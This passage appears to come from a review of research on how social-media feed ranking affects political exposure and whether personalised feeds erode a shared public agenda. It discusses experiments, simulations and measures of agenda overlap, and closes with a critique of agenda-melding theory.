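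In another experiment, William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for social media*, they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one limited the influence of the most extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that after the election the engagement feed showed 57.3% more political posts than the chronological one. Compared with a chronological feed, the ranked feed showed about 8% more on X in 2023 and fewer on Facebook in 2020. Ranking can thus make politics as a whole more or less prominent, depending on the platform and period.

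### Slanted video recommendations

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, by Naijia Liu and colleagues, reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube, using real videos. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose four more, each from a list of four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version.

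Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their opinions. The exceptions, both in one experiment, were small shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and moderates. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the videos themselves and made some sequences increasingly extreme, to imitate the "rabbit hole" that critics of YouTube describe.

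The slanted list was a weak version of a filter bubble, because it always followed the latest video. A single choice from the other side would turn the next list around. For someone who picks at random, the chance that each choice matches the side of the opening video is:

- first choice: 0.75
- second: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625
- third: 0.563
- fourth: 0.531

The average is about 0.62 for the slanted lists and 0.50 for the balanced lists. The slanted lists raised the share of congenial videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and the share that conservatives chose by 12. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives.

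The opening video had a clearer effect. Moderates assigned a liberal opening video ended up with different opinions from those assigned a conservative one, and the difference was two or three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. A whole video on one side can therefore change people's opinions at least briefly, which makes it less surprising that half a video did not. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects from months or years of viewing.

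Participants also slightly preferred videos that matched their own politics. Liberals and conservatives watched congenial videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. This preference was much weaker than in older laboratory studies, perhaps because people often could not tell a video's politics from its thumbnail.

### What randomising individuals leaves out

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stayed the same. A platform that changes its ranking changes it for nearly everyone, and people influence one another. A simple equation shows the difference:

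outcome = a + b × T + c × P

An experiment compares people whose feeds have changed with people whose feeds have not. The share of all users with changed feeds is practically the same for both groups, so the experiment can estimate only the effect of a change to a person's own feed. Changing the feed for everyone would have that effect plus any effect of raising the share of users with changed feeds.

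The effect that spreads through other people can be larger than the direct effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite a Facebook experiment in which users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. Influence between people can also work in the opposite direction, for instance if a surge of conservative posts provokes liberals to organise.

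Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds may miss much of the agenda-setting effect, because people in the two groups talk to each other. Suppose a change in ranking makes immigration seem more important to a woman, and she brings it up with her brother, who is in the control group, so that it becomes more important to him too. The researchers will see a smaller difference between the groups, even though the change has influenced both.

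Publishers and politicians also respond to ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the 2020 experiments could not capture how a ranking system changes what people post. Nyhan and colleagues' participants made up about one in 10,000 of Facebook's American users, too few to give any newspaper a reason to change its headlines.

Experiments that take away a feature can also miss the lasting effects of earlier use. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare them to asking long-time users of a language app to stop for a week. The users would remain almost as fluent, but this would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, years of using Facebook's ranking could have affected people in ways that persisted after they lost it in 2020.

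Simulation is one way to estimate effects on a whole public. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. In every month studied, when all simulated users had a chronological feed, they spread their attention over more accounts, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. An experiment on individuals could not have detected that change in the network.

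The model's results are less certain than a field experiment's. Its monthly estimates of segregation had a correlation of 0.61 with the real ones, and Pisani and colleagues had to use retweets to infer what users saw. The researchers also treated the number of posts by politicians and outlets as fixed, so the model leaves out any change in what those accounts would publish under a chronological feed.

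Researchers could also randomise weeks instead of people. King, Schneer and White did this, so their results included people who heard about an article from someone else. A platform could do the same by changing its ranking for a whole country in randomly chosen weeks. This would work best for effects that fade quickly, because users who followed new accounts under one ranking, as they did on X, would still see those accounts' posts the week after.

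## Whether personalised feeds leave a shared public agenda

In 1968, McCombs and Shaw could speak of one public agenda in Chapel Hill because its voters drew on the same few news sources. Users of ranked feeds instead each receive a different selection of posts. Early forecasters such as Chaffee, Metzger and Sunstein expected that a wider choice of channels would be enough to weaken common priorities. Whether this has happened depends partly on how a shared agenda is defined.

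### Three ways to share an agenda

People can share an agenda in three senses:

- They name the same issues as important.
- They rank those issues in the same order.
- They know which issues other people think important.

Democrats and Republicans could all name prices, immigration and health care as the country's main problems but rank them differently, with Democrats putting health care first and Republicans putting immigration first. Each party may also be wrong about the other's list, and two neighbours who never discuss politics could agree about everything without knowing it.

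Newspaper readers used to have some idea of what other readers had seen, because every subscriber received the same front page. Someone who sees a post about food prices in a ranked feed can't tell whether her neighbour saw it too. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes a similar problem with targeted campaign messages. A voter who receives many messages about one issue may assume it is central to a party's campaign, while the party is telling other voters about something else.

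People's posts are a poor guide to which issues they think are important. *What I tweet is not what I think* (Zhang, 2021) used a survey of 854 people around the 2020 American election, together with posts on Twitter, and found that the issues people called important in the survey differed from those they tweeted about. A user who judged the public's priorities from her feed could therefore be wrong even if the feed showed her a fair sample of everyone's posts. Researchers who measure the public agenda from posts have the same problem.

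### What pooled figures hide

Pooling can hide a split, as in the example of two channels whose viewers ranked immigration, prices and the climate in opposite orders. A second invented example, with four issues, shows how to measure such a split. Two equally large groups name the most important problem:

| Issue | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |
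| Prices | 30% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Health care | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Climate | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |

The groups again rank the issues in opposite orders, but a pooled media agenda with the proportions in the last column would match the pooled public agenda perfectly.

Real studies often pool the public in this way. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026), a review, describes a study that compared which issues were prominent together in American news and in Gallup polls from 2007 to 2011. The annual correlations ranged from .65 to .87. As the review points out, the polling data describe the public as a whole rather than the connections individuals make between issues, and both agendas may have reflected the same events.

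To find out whether groups share an agenda, researchers can calculate the chance that two randomly chosen people name the same issue, first within a group and then between groups. In the example, the chances are:

same group: 0.50² + 0.30² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365

different groups: 2 × (0.50 × 0.05) + 2 × (0.30 × 0.15) = 0.14

If the two groups had the same agenda, these figures would be equal. For instance, if both groups answered in the pooled proportions, each would be about 0.25.

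The usual measure of disagreement cannot detect this kind of split. Agenda diversity is how widely a population's answers spread across issues, and researchers often calculate it with Shannon's H:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here pᵢ is the share of people who name issue i, and n is the number of issues. H is 0 if everyone names the same issue and 1 if the answers are evenly spread. In the example, H is 0.82 within each group and almost 1 for everyone combined. It would also be almost 1 if there were no opposing groups and people had varied concerns.

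Americans' answers about the country's main problem have become more diverse. *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity* (Wagner, 2023) reports that 28% named defence, the top problem in 1972, while 15.6% named government operations, the top problem in 2019. Diversity has generally risen since the mid to late 1980s, so the rise began long before ranked feeds existed. The rise shows that Americans agree less often about the main problem, but not that they have divided into camps.

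Researchers could measure the overlap between two users' feeds in the same way, by taking the smaller of the two shares for each issue and adding these up. Feeds with the same proportions as groups A and B would overlap by 5 + 15 + 15 + 5 = 40%. This calculation has to use issues rather than posts, because two feeds can cover the same issues in the same proportions without having any posts in common. The audits of X, TikTok and YouTube sorted political posts by side or source, so they do not provide this comparison.

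Loru, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Ideology and polarization set the agenda on social media*, give a real example of how pooling hides individual differences. They sorted influential Twitter accounts into six categories, such as activists and media, and used the Gini index to measure how unevenly people spread their retweets among them, from 0 (evenly) to 1 (all to one category). In the debate about the 2021 climate summit, the median user scored 0.73, but the pooled retweets scored 0.28. Most users had favourite categories, but these differed between users and largely cancelled out when pooled.

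Some of that gap is due to small numbers of retweets. The sample included anyone with at least six retweets, and a person who spread six retweets at random over six categories would score about 0.54 on average. Any comparison of individual feeds would also need to allow for chance, since two short samples from identical feeds will differ.

### Party gaps

American partisans have different priorities but also share some. In a Pew Research Center survey described by the think tank Brookings (2015), global warming and the needs of the poor mattered much more to Democrats, and military strength and moral breakdown more to Republicans. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents still agreed on a set of "top priorities". *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reported that British and American participants alike most often mentioned the economy and cost of living,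 immigration, health care and climate change, though the issues that each party's supporters mentioned broadly followed party lines.

The form of the question affects how much agreement a survey finds. If people can call any number of issues a top priority, supporters of both parties can endorse the same long list, such as immigration, prices, health care and climate, but if they have to name one problem, small differences in emphasis can lead them to give different answers.

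Broad categories can also create agreement. According to the GDELT Project's *Public "Agendamelding" In The United States*, an analysis of Gallup surveys from 2015 to 2020 found that audiences with different ideologies had similar agendas. The analysis covered the five most popular issues, including "the government and politicians". A Democrat who named Donald Trump and a Republican who named the Democrats in Congress could both be counted in that category. Choosing the most popular issues also makes agreement more likely, because an issue that matters mainly to one party has less chance of being included.

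Gaps between the parties in the issues people name as important do not show that feeds have divided people, because someone may have become a Democrat out of concern for the climate and would name that issue whatever her feed contained. The 2023 experiment on X is better evidence that a feed can affect these gaps, because turning on algorithmic ranking moved users towards Republican priorities.

If the gaps grow, politics may reinforce them. Barberá and colleagues found in *Who Leads?* that members of Congress tend to follow their own supporters' priorities, so the two parties' legislators would probably spend more time on different problems.

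### Ideology and attention

Loru and colleagues' evidence mainly concerns which side people take, although their title suggests that ideology determines which issues people discuss. They collected English-language tweets about the climate summit, COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, then placed users on a scale according to whose posts they retweeted. Each debate had a large camp and a smaller opposing one. More than 90% of users in the large camp in one debate were also in the large camp in the others.

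The researchers found the tweets by searching for keywords, so everyone in each dataset was already discussing the issue. The data therefore can't show whether the camps would have chosen different issues. Many members of the camps discussed the same issues and retweeted opposing accounts, which means they disagreed within a shared agenda.

*Climate Change in the European Political Debate* (2026) comes closer to measuring attention to issues. European parties with different political orientations devoted substantially different shares of their communication to climate and the environment, but the differences did not follow a simple left-right pattern. A user who follows only one party could therefore see much more or much less about the climate than someone who follows another. Within that subject, audiences mostly reacted to topics in about the same proportions as the parties posted about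 them. But people can react only to what a party posts, so the match does not show that they would have chosen the same mix.

In an online experiment with 433 Americans in February 2021, Wagner tested whether choice itself makes agendas more diverse. Some participants chose a story from ten headlines on different issues, others saw a single item about immigration, and a control group saw no news. They then rated the importance of 15 issues. On average, those who could choose rated 10.45 issues as important, compared with 9.66 for those who saw the immigration item and 10.27 for the control group.

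Wagner counted how many issues each person thought important, not how much people disagreed, so the statistically significant difference between choosing and having no choice (p = 0.033) doesn't show that choice drives people apart. If everyone had rated all 15 issues as important, the measure would have reached its maximum even though they all agreed. The group that could choose barely differed from the control group, so most of the gap came from the single immigration item. That item may have narrowed people's attention, but with only one such story, the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effect of having no choice.

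### People who avoid the news

News avoidance means staying away from the news, either deliberately or because something else is more appealing. It differs from partisan selective exposure in that the person avoids news from both sides. Prior's cable viewers who switched to a cookery programme were avoiding news in this way.

People who avoid the news do not necessarily prioritise a different set of issues. They will still notice rising rents and food prices, but they are less likely to hear about a foreign war or a government scandal. News avoidance should therefore remove unobtrusive issues, which people learn about mainly through the media, from the shared agenda more than obtrusive issues, which they experience directly.

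For *Testing the Agendamelding Theory* (2018), Minooie surveyed 1,069 American adults in June 2018 and compared the problems they named with news coverage. The correlation was .77 among people with a high need for orientation and .23 among those with a low need. This difference may partly reflect how Minooie sorted people, since relevance depended on whether they were interested in the subject of the problem they had named. The low group was also much smaller (283 people, compared with 783), which makes its ranking of issues less reliable.

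### Does incidental exposure reach them?

Incidental exposure happens when people come across news while doing something else, as the "inadvertent" viewers of network television did. A feed can similarly expose people to news by placing a story between two holiday photographs.

The Reuters Institute's *Social Media and Incidental Exposure* reports on a 2017 survey in 36 markets. Twenty-six per cent of respondents saw news on Facebook while using it for other reasons, 19% considered it a useful source of news, and 23% used it but generally saw no news there. People who came across news incidentally on Facebook used about 20% more online news brands than people who did not use Facebook. For YouTube and Twitter, the difference was about 50%.

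Researchers disagree about whether incidental exposure reaches people who are uninterested in politics or mainly gives more news to those who already follow it. The survey cannot settle this, because people who use Twitter may be more interested in current events than people who don't, and would then use more news brands even without it. Users also influence what they come across. In the same survey, 36% had added an account because of its news, and around one in five had blocked someone over news they posted.

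Feezell's experiment gives some support to the hopeful view, but only if the feed shows uninterested people political posts. Even then, incidental exposure can widen the gap between them and interested people. Suppose that before joining a platform, one woman sees 20 political stories a week and her uninterested brother sees none. If the feed adds 40 for her and 4 for him, the gap between them grows from 20 stories to 56.

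Even four stories may help maintain a shared agenda if they cover the issue everyone else is reading about. In Bryanov's experiment, six headlines swayed about one person in sixteen. The brother's four stories would probably help much less if they covered four minor subjects.

Political posts can also reach people through their hobbies. Zaman and colleagues found that ostensibly non-political Facebook pages and groups supplied a major share of the political content users could have seen. A member of a gardening group, for example, might read about water policy there. This exposure depends less on political interest, but the researchers measured what the pages and groups published, so they could not tell how many people with little interest in politics saw it.

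### What keeps agendas together

Different feeds can still emphasise the same issues if the outlets that supply them do. Gruszczynski (2020), in *How Media Storms and Topic Diversity Influence Agenda Fragmentation*, compared the three American television networks, CNN and MSNBC together, and Fox News from 2007 to mid-2012. For each seven-day period, he calculated the time each gave to every broad subject, then correlated the results.

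The outlets' agendas became more alike when one or a few issues dominated the news, particularly during media storms, which are sudden and sustained surges of coverage. In quieter periods, outlets returned to issues that suited their own audiences. Storms can spread by imitation, as editors move reporters to a story that their rivals are covering, which leaves less airtime for other issues. Agendas clearly converged when the storm was on the broadcast networks, but Gruszczynski found no similar effect for cable news.

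As in the Chapel Hill study, the correlation depends mostly on the largest issues, so it overstates agreement when one story dominates the news. Suppose two channels each spend 60% of their time on a financial crash. One gives three other issues 25%, 10% and 5% of its time, and the other gives them 5%, 10% and 25%. The correlation is 0.78, even though the channels rank the three smaller issues in opposite orders. During a real crash, their viewers might share a main concern but few other priorities.

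Imitation may also have weakened since 2012. *Unpacking media bias in the growing divide between cable and network news* describes a growing difference between the two, and treats the choice of topics separately from how channels discuss them. Online, Zhang found that news organisations' Twitter accounts had similar agendas to their websites in 2020.

Ranking by popularity can also give users posts in common. A story that rises on Reddit's r/popular becomes prominent for all its users at once. But this happens only if the platform combines everyone's reactions, whereas D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment used separate lists for left and right. Ranking can also concentrate attention while reducing the overlap between audiences, as it did in the simulation of Italian Twitter.

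People also get news outside their feeds. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* found that at most a few per cent of Americans had partisan-segregated news diets online. On television the figure was as high as 17%, and those viewers were more likely than online audiences to keep such diets over time. Most people therefore saw some news from beyond their own political side, though this does not show that they saw the same issues.

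The best evidence that a shared agenda persists comes from Sweden. *Still an Agenda Setter* compared news coverage with opinion on 12 issues from 1992 to 2014, for the public as a whole and for individuals, and found very little evidence that traditional news media had lost influence. The data end before short-video feeds became common, but traditional media still reach more Swedish voters than any other channel, according to Svenskarna och internet, a Swedish survey of internet use. Young Swedes rely much more on social media for political information, so the common agenda might be weaker among them.

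### Agenda-melding

In 1999, Donald Shaw, one of the two researchers behind the Chapel Hill study, and his colleagues tried to combine selective exposure and agenda-setting in a single theory. *Individuals, Groups, and Agenda Melding* starts from people's wish to belong. As Minooie explains it, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A person decides to join a group, or is born into one.
2. She may not know which issues matter to its members.
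3. If so, she feels a need for orientation.
4. She turns to the media or people who can tell her.
5. Those sources make certain issues, and certain aspects of them, more important to her.

People meld, or blend, agendas from three sources. "Vertical" media, such as national newspapers, address the public as a whole. "Horizontal" media, which include friends, specialist magazines and partisan talk shows, serve particular communities. The third source is a person's own experience and views. For example, an unemployed man may think jobs are the main problem even when neither the news nor his friends discuss them. In simplified form:

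personal agenda = a × general media + b × communities + c × own views

The weights a, b and c can differ from person to person, which describes modern audiences well. But if researchers can choose the weights after seeing someone's answers, the formula will fit almost any agenda. To test it, they need to measure the weights separately and then use them to predict the answers.

Minooie's survey attempted such a test. He compared the problems people named with coverage in general media (Kendall's tau = .61), the agenda of horizontal media (.40), and the issue each person would make everyone care about if they had a magic wand (.51). The public's answers resembled all three agendas, but agenda-setting already predicts a match with the news, and people would be expected to call the issues they care about important.

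The theory also implies that people who use a source more should have an agenda closer to that source's, but heavy and light users barely differed. The correlation with general media was .61 for heavy users and .60 for light users, and the correlation with horizontal media was .40 for both. But Minooie used one pooled horizontal agenda for everyone, drawn from sources such as trending tweets, *National Geographic* and *The Rachel Maddow Show*. A conservative who followed conservative groups would have had a different community agenda, so this was a poor test of how chosen communities affect their members.

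Minooie then used regression to estimate how much weight different people gave to each source, and concluded that younger people and Democrats relied more on social media. The method cannot support this, because the outcome and the three main predictors were all derived from the issue each person named. Someone who named guns received a 3 for the outcome, because guns ranked third among the public, and a 14 for the media agenda, because guns ranked fourteenth in the news. Everyone who named guns received the same scores, regardless of how many newspapers they read.

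*Agendamelding* (Shaw, Minooie and colleagues, 2019) tested a formula for predicting which community (such as Republicans, Democrats or independents) voters would lean towards in the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections. Since partisans already have different priorities, the formula would be useful only if it predicted people's leanings better than a simpler guide, such as their previous vote.

Agenda-melding makes one distinctive prediction, that people who want to join a group but know little about it will be the most eager to learn its agenda. Festinger's theory gives little reason to expect this of people who are not yet committed to the group. Need for orientation predicts that they will look for information, but not that they will choose the group's own sources over general news. Researchers could test this by following people who have just moved to a new town or joined a union and recording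 which sources they use before their priorities change.

Existing studies mostly look at people who already belong to a community. In one that Minooie describes, members of a fan site for the restaurant chain Chipotle tended to emphasise the same qualities of the brand as other members. They may have learned this from the site, or joined because they already liked the same things about the restaurant.
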